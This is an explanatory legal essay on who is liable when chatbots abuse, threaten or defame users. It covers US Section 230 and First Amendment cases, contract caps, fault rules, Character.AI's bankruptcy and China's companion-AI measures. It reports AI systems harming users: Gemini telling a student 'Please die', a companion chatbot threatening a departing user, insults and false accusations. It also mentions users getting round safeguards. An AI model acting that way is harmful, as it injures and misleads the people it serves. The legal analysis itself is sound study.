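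In *Forrest v. Meta*, the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements that used his name and face to promote fraudulent investments. Scammers supplied the basic material, but Forrest alleged that Meta's software decided how the finished advertisements looked, partly by using generative AI to adjust them to the audience. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts let much of the case proceed because, on those allegations, he could not rule out that Meta's tools had contributed to what made the advertisements illegal. Goldman thinks Pitts accepted vague allegations too readily and that an older case on similar facts, *Goddard v. Google*, should have led him to dismiss the case.

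*Bouck v. Meta* (2026) went further. The plaintiffs had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock after seeing advertisements such as one in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary seemed to promote a private group for stock tips (Tushnet (2026), *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). They alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool called Advantage+ Creative. If an advertiser tells the tool to promise astronomical weekly returns, it generates a set of advertisements that make that promise and adds its own text and images to make them persuasive.

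On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". The same day, he upheld the defence in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of the two rulings, which is that immunity covers text that a model repeats verbatim from its sources or its user, but not text that it writes.

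If that is right, an abused user's position is stronger than the *Bouck* plaintiffs'. The scammers in *Bouck* had asked for a fraudulent promise and the resulting text still counted as Meta's, whereas Reddy had not asked for abuse. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, and other judges are free to disagree.

Meta also argued that a program, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to give the first review to software and could not then plead ignorance. By that reasoning, a deployer whose filter scanned an abusive reply and let it through could hardly claim not to have known about it. Goldman finds the passage superficial, and he is right that Seeborg never explained when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge.

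The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had written the false statements, but that argument brought their case under another federal statute, which bars state-law suits of this type over false statements that induce people to buy securities. Seeborg dismissed the case on that ground in June. Goldman calls this pattern a "switcheroo". An insulted chatbot user faces a version of it, because showing that Google wrote "Please die" doesn't show that Google intended distress or that a few bad nights are severe harm.

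Some courts also avoid the question of authorship by looking at the type of claim. In 2026, Massachusetts's highest court unanimously held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims that Meta had designed Instagram to exploit children's vulnerabilities and misled consumers about its safety, because those claims concerned Meta's own conduct. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (Goldman, 2026) criticises the decision. A user who complains of a broken stop command could likewise argue that the claim concerns the company's own conduct, even if the judge thought that others had authored the generated text.

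Courts have not yet had to rule directly on a chatbot or image generator. *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) reported in January that American courts had still not decided whether a generative model creates its output or only hosts it. A proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, might force an answer. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*), but no ruling on immunity appears to be public.

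### Losing the defence has become more expensive

Companies have valued Section 230 largely because it could end a case early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made that harder by holding, in *California v. Meta*, that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), writing for the digital-rights group EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, calls the decision misguided because services will have to fight long and costly cases before they can appeal. Techdirt makes the same complaint in its headline, *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026).

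For a chatbot user, the practical gain is that the company may have to hand over its records sooner, and may prefer to settle.

In August 2026 the court in *Forrest* found that Meta had been grossly negligent in failing to preserve data on how its tools had altered the scam advertisements. Where complete records are missing, the case will proceed on the assumption that the tools made the alterations they had prepared. Any company that might want to argue that a user's prompt, or somebody else's web page, produced an abusive reply now has good reason to keep records of how the reply was generated.

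### Why companies have not invoked it, and what Congress has done

Several chatbot companies have not invoked Section 230 when sued. OpenAI did not invoke it in *Walters*, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, and won on ordinary defamation law. Character Technologies did not invoke it in *Garcia*, according to the online guide AI Standard of Care. Google sought to dismiss *Starbuck* on three grounds, none of which was immunity.

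The Institute for Security and Technology sees this as a tactic, because a company that can win on other grounds has no reason to risk a precedent against the whole industry. That is plausible, but the companies may also expect to lose. At a 2023 Senate hearing, a senator told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 doesn't apply to generative AI (Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all* reproduces the exchange).

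Congress could remove the doubt about immunity. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it, Fortune reported. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbots sue developers (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). Neither bill appears to have become law. The AI LEAD Act would do more for users than the 2023 bill, which would have removed a defence without giving users a new claim.

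### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The US First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It applies to private lawsuits too, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for their words is using state power.

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the chatbot's output was speech and that the First Amendment barred all of Megan Garcia's claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that basis. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reported, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage" (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*). She left the question open, although the headline of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) suggests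 a final ruling, and the case settled before she returned to it.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech organisation FIRE asked for an immediate appeal. It argued that early decisions about a new medium shape the law for years and that uncertainty would discourage expression in the meantime. It also said that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media, as the Supreme Court had done with films and video games.

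FIRE's argument is stronger, at least as a general rule. If chatbot output were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor without violating the First Amendment. Courts seem unlikely to accept that. Conway's doubt is easier to defend if it is about who is speaking.

The model has no constitutional rights, but the company can claim to be the speaker because it chooses the training data, the tone and the rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social-media platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined that decision, questioned whether this still holds when a company leaves the judgement to an AI tool. It would be awkward for Google to defend Gemini's message to Reddy as its own expression, because Google said the message broke its policies.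 But the message could still be Google's speech, just as a misprint is still a newspaper's speech.

A company that claims the words as its own speech also weakens any argument under Section 230 that they are someone else's. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit reasoned that if TikTok's feed was TikTok's own expression, it was not information from another provider. Judge Orrick saw no such conflict in *Ryan*, where he thought the First Amendment would probably defeat the claims that Section 230 barred, but that case involved a platform that removed a user's posts. Arguing both positions is very difficult when a model composes the text, which may be another reason Character Technologies chose the First Amendment.

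Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law barred it from serving.

The argument from a right to receive speech is strange when the plaintiff is the user. Google would be telling Reddy that his claim must fail because of a right to receive the message he is complaining about. It could more sensibly invoke the rights of other users, who would lose dark humour or frank criticism if every cruel sentence led to a lawsuit. But hardly anyone wants to receive unprompted abuse while doing homework, so those users' rights are a weak objection to liability for it.

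Later cases have not settled the question. In August 2026 a federal judge in California again refused to block a state law on algorithmic feeds for children, telling Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what will interest a viewer are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). But a chatbot's sentences look much more like speech than a feed's ranking of items does. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in the litigation over the Florida State University shooting. The widow of one victim told the court in October 2026 that it does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), but no decision appears to be public.

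### Insults, threats and lies

If courts do treat a chatbot's words like a person's, American free-speech law has no general exception for its insults. The exception for "fighting words" covers only face-to-face abuse likely to provoke immediate violence, and a chatbot is not physically present with the user. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), a case about a magazine's crude parody of a preacher, the Supreme Court warned that a jury asked to decide what is "outrageous" may simply punish opinions it dislikes.

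In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects speech on purely private matters less than speech on public issues. It threw out the emotional-distress damages that a dead marine's father had won against a church that picketed near the funeral, because the church's signs mostly addressed public issues. A message telling one student that he is a burden on society has little to do with public debate. The First Amendment might therefore allow a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress over a message like Gemini's, if the user could prove the rest of the claim.

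The First Amendment does not protect true threats, which are serious expressions that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required at least recklessness from the speaker. The words in that case were close to Gemini's. Billy Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, including "Die. Don't need you." Without deciding whether the messages were threats, the Court set aside his conviction because Colorado had to show only that a reasonable person would find them threatening, not that he was aware they could seem so.

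The Court wanted to avoid silencing people who fear that a jury will misread them. Ayres and Balkin think this reason does not apply to a program. *Counterman* was also a criminal case, and it is unclear how far its rule extends to a civil claim against a company whose chatbot threatens a customer. If the rule applies in full, the user must show that somebody at the company knew of the risk and disregarded it, as in the example of the companion chatbot that threatens a departing user after two reports.

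Defamation is actionable too, but under *Gertz* a state may not impose liability for it without fault, at least when the subject is of public concern. Conway's question of whether chatbot output is speech matters most here. If it is, a plaintiff cannot avoid proving negligence by calling a false accusation a defective product. Otherwise, the Constitution would not stop a state from making vendors strictly liable for every false accusation their models generate.

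Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech hardly affects today's lawsuits over mere rudeness. If Jianghan had received "get lost" in California, he would have no tort claim for a single insult, even if the reply didn't count as speech and so lacked First Amendment protection. The question would matter if a legislature created such a claim, for instance by giving users a fixed sum for every abusive reply. A law that penalises words for being insulting targets their content, and courts strike down most such laws when speech is at stake. Courts would be much more likely to uphold a narrower law against unprovoked threats, or one requiring a working stop command.

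### The European hosting exemption

The EU's nearest equivalent to Section 230, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, is narrower. It exempts hosting services from liability for storing illegal information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user, and a host loses the exemption if it learns of the illegal content and fails to act quickly.

An abusive reply comes from the company's own model, so the exemption fits it badly. According to an account quoted by Techdirt, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for an AI Overview in 2026 because the overview was Google's own content and drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court's injunction was temporary, and the EU's Court of Justice has not decided the point.

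The exemption is more plausible for material that users store on the service, such as a persona they have written. A transcript that a user publishes through a share link is harder to classify, because the user chose to publish it but the company's model wrote half of it. Even if the exemption applied, the company would have to act promptly once somebody reported the transcript as illegal.

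## Which company pays, and can contracts or the user's own conduct shift the loss?

The deployer is usually the easiest company to hold responsible, because it offers the chatbot to the public and controls how the service runs. The developer may have to pay too, particularly if it helped build the service. Users who provoked the abuse may recover less or nothing. Terms of service can cap a claim or send it to a private arbitrator, although courts refuse to enforce some of these terms. A user who wins may still go unpaid if the company has run out of money, and people with claims against Character.AI may soon face this problem.

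### The chain of defendants

| Party | What it controls | Main ground for suing it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and updates of the model | Defective component, careless training | It may know little about the finished service |
| Deployer | Standing instructions, filters, age limits, advertising, complaints | Negligence, product liability | The limits on claims for emotional harm |
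| Creator of a custom character | The persona and its opening message | Intentional infliction of distress | Often anonymous and unable to pay |
| App store | The listing, payments and removal | Selling a defective product | Section 230, and no part in the design |
| Parent company | Ownership, budgets, sometimes safety policy | Its own part in the wrong | The law treats it as a separate company |

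A small Canadian case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), shows how a deployer can become responsible for its chatbot's words. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said customers could buy a ticket first and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days, which contradicted another page of the airline's website. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within days, and tried for months to get the refund, without success.

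The tribunal held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

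The tribunal found Air Canada liable even though the airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was using. This helps users, who often cannot tell which model is behind a service. But the decision has limited weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow academics that it was "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. It also concerned a customer who lost money by relying on wrong information. Vidhay Reddy did not rely on Gemini's message in that sense, so *Moffatt* would help him attribute the words to Google but not establish that Google had a duty to spare him distress.

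### Google's position in *Garcia*

The claims against Google in *Garcia* show how a company that does not run the chatbot might be liable. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on language models at Google before leaving in 2021 to found Character Technologies. Megan Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the Character.AI app and supplied the computing power to run it. In August 2024 Google licensed Character Technologies' models, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and rehired both founders. Google answered that the two companies were entirely separate and that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

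Under American product law, a component supplier is liable if the component is itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. A steelmaker that sells sound steel is not liable for another company's badly designed ladder. Judge Anne Conway let the component-supplier claim against Google proceed, along with a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. The case settled before Garcia had to prove her allegations.

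A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model on standard terms has a better defence than Google had, because it takes no part in designing each customer's app. But that defence only answers the argument that the developer helped integrate the model into the app. If the model tends to abuse people whatever instructions it gets, it is itself a defective component. An expert could test this by running the same conversation with and without the deployer's standing instructions. If the abuse disappears without them, the deployer is the better defendant.

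The settlements leave the division of responsibility unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that the January filings contained no admission of liability and disclosed no details, so outsiders can't tell how much Google paid, if anything. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that Google also joined settlements with minors in Colorado.

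Plaintiffs are still suing founders as well as companies. A complaint filed in California on 13 August 2026 names Character Technologies, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Gibbs Mura. Founders are personally liable for torts they commit themselves, but being a founder or director is not enough to make them liable.

Parent companies have a similar defence. The US Supreme Court said in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent is generally not liable for its subsidiary's acts. To hold the parent liable, a user would have to show that it took part in the wrong, for instance by ordering a launch that the subsidiary's safety staff opposed, or that the two companies were separate only on paper.

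In the United States, users would have a weak claim against an app store. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Apple from claims over a fraudulent cryptocurrency app in its store. An app store that lists another company's chatbot could make much the same argument, and its case would be stronger than that of the company whose model generated the abuse.

A user could sue the creator of a custom character for intentional infliction of emotional distress, since the creator may be the only person involved who meant to be cruel. But the user would first need a court order to learn the creator's name, and the creator might be a teenager with no money to pay damages.

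### When someone else runs the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Character.AI's chief executive told the bankruptcy court that the company had cut costs by further training such open-weight models instead of developing its own, according to 404 Media's reporting as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

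A user whom such a service abuses can still sue the deployer. The original developer is much harder to sue successfully, because it cannot see the conversations, correct the copies or switch them off. Further training by the deployer also weakens the causal link between the developer and the harm. A short round of training calmed Gemma, so a careless round can presumably make a model worse. The link is stronger if the deployer ran the model unchanged.

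Developers also try to pass the risk on by contract. Meta's licence for its Llama models disclaims liability and requires licensees to indemnify Meta, or cover its losses, if a third party sues. The abused user of a Llama-based app never agreed to that licence, so it cannot defeat the user's claim and only affects which company bears the cost afterwards.

If people run a model on their own computers, they are also its deployers, so the developer is the only company left to sue. The developer will argue, with some merit, that only the user could have added a filter.

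The new EU product liability directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer itself. There is likely to be dispute over whether a large company is acting outside a commercial activity when it gives away a model that promotes its other services.

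### Provocation, consent and the user's share

Most American states reduce damages according to the injured person's share of the blame, a rule called **comparative fault**. Suppose a user taunts a companion chatbot for weeks, even after its replies become vicious, and develops depression. If a jury puts the loss at $50,000 and assigns 30% of the fault to the user, the user receives $50,000 × (1 − 0.30) = $35,000. These figures are illustrative, since no American jury appears to have valued such a claim.

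The amount a user can recover also depends on the state. If the jury assigned the user 60% of the fault, California would still allow $20,000. Michigan would allow nothing for distress, because it bars those damages when the user bears more than half of the fault. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a user who is even slightly at fault usually recovers nothing in negligence.

Fault here means carelessness about one's own safety, not bad manners. Swearing at a chatbot is a natural reaction to a bad answer, and few users know, as vendors do, that models tend to match the tone of their prompts. A jury might reasonably assign a rude user 10% of the fault or none, and much more to someone who spent an evening trying to provoke a threat.

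A user who asks for abuse may have consented to it. Under the related doctrine of **assumption of risk**, people who choose a risky activity accept its inherent dangers. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a woman hurt in a casual game of touch football lost her case against another player. The California Supreme Court held that players have no duty to each other to remove the game's inherent risks, but they may not injure each other intentionally or play with complete recklessness.

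By analogy, someone who asks a chatbot to make fun of them accepts jokes that may hurt, at least until they type "stop", but not threats against their children, which aren't part of that activity.

Companies have a stronger defence when users try to get round a model's safeguards. In its November 2025 response to the Raine family, OpenAI blamed misuse of ChatGPT and cited a term that forbids users from bypassing protective measures. Product law recognises misuse as a defence mainly when the company could not have foreseen it. Developers pay people to attack their models before release, so they would struggle to argue that such attacks were unforeseeable.

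Causation and fairness are better arguments for the company. An adult who works for an hour to make a chatbot say something vile has got what they wanted. Courts usually judge children differently, comparing a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age and experience, and a suicidal 16-year-old who says that his questions are for a story is behaving in a way that designers of safeguards ought to anticipate.

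A chatbot's first threat warns the user in a way that the usual notice about mistakes hardly does. If the user keeps using the app, the company could argue that a sensible person would have deleted it, and a court might refuse compensation for later harm that the user could reasonably have avoided. This argument is weak for companion apps, because a company that encourages attachment should expect some customers to find leaving difficult.

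Comparative fault traditionally does not reduce damages for an intentional tort. If a company deliberately trained its chatbot to frighten departing customers, it would have a weak argument that they should have left sooner.

### What the user agreed to

Almost every user has clicked to accept a contract. Vendors revise these contracts often, and the version the user accepted is normally the one that matters. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI warns of "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive Output", in an attempt to cover insults as well as errors. Google likewise mentions "inaccurate or offensive content that doesn't represent Google's views" in a 2023 version of its terms for generative AI.

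The damage caps are very low. OpenAI's 2024 terms limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Google's May 2024 general terms for American users set the cap at $200 or 12 months' fees. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service* reports a $100 cap for Character.AI. Applied literally to a user of a free service, a $100 cap would block recovery of more than 99% of the $35,000 in the example.

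Courts will not always enforce such a cap as written. California law forbids contracts that excuse someone from responsibility for wilful injury, and the California Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule also defeats a cap on damages. American courts are also reluctant to let companies limit their liability for gross negligence. Under the Restatement's product liability rules, a seller of new products cannot use a disclaimer to defeat a valid claim for harm to a person, which gives users another reason to argue that a chatbot is a product. A cap is most likely to survive in an ordinary negligence claim by an adult over a few bad nights, which Reddy's claim closely resembles.

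Arbitration clauses are harder to escape. They send disputes to a private decision-maker, usually with no jury and very limited rights of appeal, and US federal law strongly favours enforcing them. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 after Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. The court sent the case to arbitration, and Haynes Boone noted that as of October 2025 the docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished. The case could have produced one of the first American rulings on AI defamation, but so far it has not clarified the law for other users.

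According to ConductAtlas, Character.AI's terms require arbitration, bar class actions and let users opt out by email within 30 days of first agreeing. Few new users will think to opt out. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers have an arbitration clause with a similar opt-out, while Google's general terms require disputes to be heard in the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

ConductAtlas also describes a broad promise by users to indemnify Character.AI for losses from their use of the platform. Read literally, that promise could make an abused customer pay for the company's defence. Courts tend to read indemnities as covering only claims by outsiders unless the wording clearly goes further, and a judge would have good reason to call the literal reading unconscionable (too one-sided to enforce).

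Minors can generally cancel their contracts, and in California they can do so until a reasonable time after turning 18. But they may not be able to cancel a service's terms and keep using the service. In 2012 a federal court in Illinois held teenage Facebook users to a clause about where they could sue because they had kept using the site.

European law restricts such contract terms much more. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, courts may strike down terms that limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or personal injury, or that force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration. The product liability directive forbids companies to limit their liability under it by contract, though a court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Anna, the Viennese student with diagnosed depression in the earlier example, could therefore ignore a $100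 cap on liability. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents traders from excluding liability for personal injury caused by negligence, including impairment of a person's mental condition.

*Moffatt* gives little guidance on any of this. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so it failed to prove the defence.

Contracts between companies can matter more than those with users, because they determine who ultimately pays. In its 2023 business terms, OpenAI promised to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but required customers to indemnify it for claims arising from the applications they built. Under those terms, a small company whose support chatbot abused someone might have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

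### Will there be any money?

Google can pay almost any award from its own funds. Smaller companies often depend on insurance, and the standard American business policy covers these claims poorly. One part covers bodily injury, which in many states does not include distress alone. Another covers certain non-physical injuries, including defamation. Insurers exclude harm that the company intended, and California forbids them to cover wilful acts. A user who proves intent to avoid the limits on compensation for emotional harm, or to avoid a damage cap, may therefore lose the insurance money.

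Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. One excludes generative AI from both parts of a policy's coverage, and another only from the part that covers defamation. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Companies can buy separate cover for chatbot errors, but an abused user cannot make them do so.

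Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing, the company cited both its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities". The costs were probably the larger problem. Bot Mutiny, citing 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

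A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but does not normally protect co-defendants, so suits against Google and the founders can in principle continue. The papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October do not address how the court will treat the lawsuits.

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyer would then get the business without its old debts, and creditors would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder for the app, signed a contract on 16 November that required a court finding that it has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. The auction later raised the contract's $10 million price,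 so the other terms may have changed too.

Such a finding would probably bind users who knew about the sale. In a 2003 case about Trans World Airlines, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let a buyer take the airline free of employees' discrimination claims. A user who had no proper notice has a better argument. In 2016 another appeals court refused to let the new General Motors use its sale order to block claims by some car owners whom the old company had never told about faulty ignition switches.

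The sale will not raise much for creditors. Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million to license some of the technology. The cash totals $44.7 million, but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. It is unclear whether those debts include injury claims. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and injured users normally rank with the ordinary creditors. The Colorado settlements were still awaiting court approval at the end of July, so any part that Character Technologies had not paid by October is also at risk.

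The sale could also affect evidence. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will receive adult users' chat histories but no accounts or data from users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but a child who wants to sue needs the chats, and the announcement does not specify who will keep them. The judge was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

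If the deployer is bankrupt, the user depends more on the other companies in the chain, and the rules on dividing the loss can cost the user a lot. In a California negligence case, each company owes only its own share of damages for distress. If the illustrative $35,000 were all for distress, and the jury had assigned 45% of the fault to the deployer and 25% to the developer, the developer would pay $12,500. The user would have to claim the other $22,500 from the bankrupt deployer alongside its other creditors. California courts make an exception for companies that supplied the same defective product, any of which can owe the full amount. If a court accepted that the chatbot was a defective product and the model a defective part of it, the developer could have to pay the whole $35,000.

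## What do statutes and regulators already require?

China bans verbal abuse of users by companion chatbots, and the United States, the EU and Britain have no close equivalent. But the Chinese rules give users no right to compensation for that abuse, and they probably do not cover ordinary assistants. American statutes on companion chatbots focus on self-harm, disclosure and children, so a company whose chatbot merely insults an adult usually breaks none of them. The most useful statute for a user is California's, which lets some people claim at least $1,000 without proving severe distress.

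### What China bans

Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July.

English summaries of China's AI companion rules differ in which prohibitions they mention. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, for example, describes the bans on fostering dependence and on manipulation but omits the ban on abuse. City-Yuwa Partners' *Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like AI Interaction Services* (2026) includes all 32 articles in Japanese, and *Regulation and Compliance Boundaries of Human-like AI Interaction* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the main prohibitions in Chinese.

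Article 8(2) bans *yuyan baoli*, literally "verbal violence", that damages users' dignity and mental health, along with content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. Article 8(6) forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Article 8(1), which mostly lists political and criminal content, also includes content that insults or defames "others".

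If a Chinese companion app sent its user Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, it would almost certainly break Article 8(2), because the message abused him and urged him to die. It is less clear whether "Get lost" would break it. The measures do not define verbal violence, but the phrase suggests something worse than rudeness. The article also joins dignity and mental health with "and", so it may require harm to both, and one curt reply that briefly annoys someone hardly damages mental health.

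Article 8 covers false accusations less clearly. A provider could argue that "others" in Article 8(1) means third parties, since the next item refers separately to "users". The user could answer that "others" means anyone other than the provider. A story like ChatGPT's about Arve Hjalmar Holmen might also count under Article 8(2) as an attack on his dignity, although "verbal violence" describes it poorly.

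Article 8 does not mention intent or carelessness, so on a literal reading, a provider breaks it the first time its model abuses anyone, however good its precautions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets it more practically, as requiring providers to check training data, filter output and moderate content.

### What Chinese providers must do, and what happens if they don't

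Several duties are directly relevant to hostile messages. Providers must have staff and technical measures to manage content, monitor the service, correct systematic errors and keep logs (Articles 9 and 10). They must also use techniques such as adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad output so that the model learns to avoid it (Article 11). If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13).

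Article 19 requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. This would apply to the companion chatbot in the earlier example that threatened a departing user. The rule less clearly helps the user who typed "stop" to end the jokes about their mother, because that user wanted different replies rather than an exit.

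Under Article 21, providers must run a complaints system with a stated procedure and deadlines, and must tell users the outcome. In an American lawsuit, the record of a complaint could be very useful to the user as proof that the provider had notice.

The rest of the measures are mainly about dependence and children. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they must remind users after every two hours of continuous use. A service needs a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done the assessment.

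The fines in Article 30 are low. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins convert to about $1,500 to $15,000. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan when a violation endangers people's life or health and causes actual harm. For a company like ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, these fines are negligible, and an order to stop the service would matter much more.

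### Is an ordinary assistant covered?

Article 2 applies the measures to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve such interaction.

The draft definition that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) released for comment in December did not include the word "continuing", which was added later. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft might cover only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. Duan and colleagues treat continuity as the decisive test in the final version, so a single customer-service chat falls outside the definition.

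The measures were not yet in force when the insults occurred. They would probably not apply to the same events today either, because neither Jianghan's coding session with Yuanbao nor the Xi'an man's request for a greeting image looks like continuing emotional interaction.

Tencent has since removed the part of Yuanbao most likely to bring it within the rules. On 30 June 2026, it shut down user-built personas and left its general assistant running, according to Just Security. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did much the same in July, although Doubao's notice attributed the change to "product function adjustments". Some users lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives, so a rule partly meant to protect users' feelings hurt some of them. Smaller companion apps stayed open.

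Removing personas does not fully settle whether a service is excluded, because the exclusion depends on what the service involves, not on what its maker calls it. For example, someone who talks to a work assistant every night about their divorce has a continuing emotional exchange with it. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Precise Regulation of Human-like AI Interaction Services* that the measures need better definitions and should state more clearly which companies they regulate.

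An older set of rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), does cover Yuanbao. Since 15 August 2023, the measures have applied to any service that generates text, images or other content for the Chinese public. Under Article 4, providers and users must not endanger other people's physical or psychological well-being or infringe their reputation or honour. Providers must also take effective steps to make output more accurate.

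Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of online content. For regulatory purposes, this removes most of the argument American companies could make under Section 230 that the words came from someone else. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance, by further training), and report it to the authorities.

Jianghan could have complained to a regulator under Article 18, but he would have had to argue that "get lost" endangered his psychological well-being, which is a weak claim. The New Year's Eve insult about a man's mother would support a somewhat stronger complaint. Under these rules the authorities can warn, criticise, order corrections and suspend the service, but they can impose fines only under another statute.

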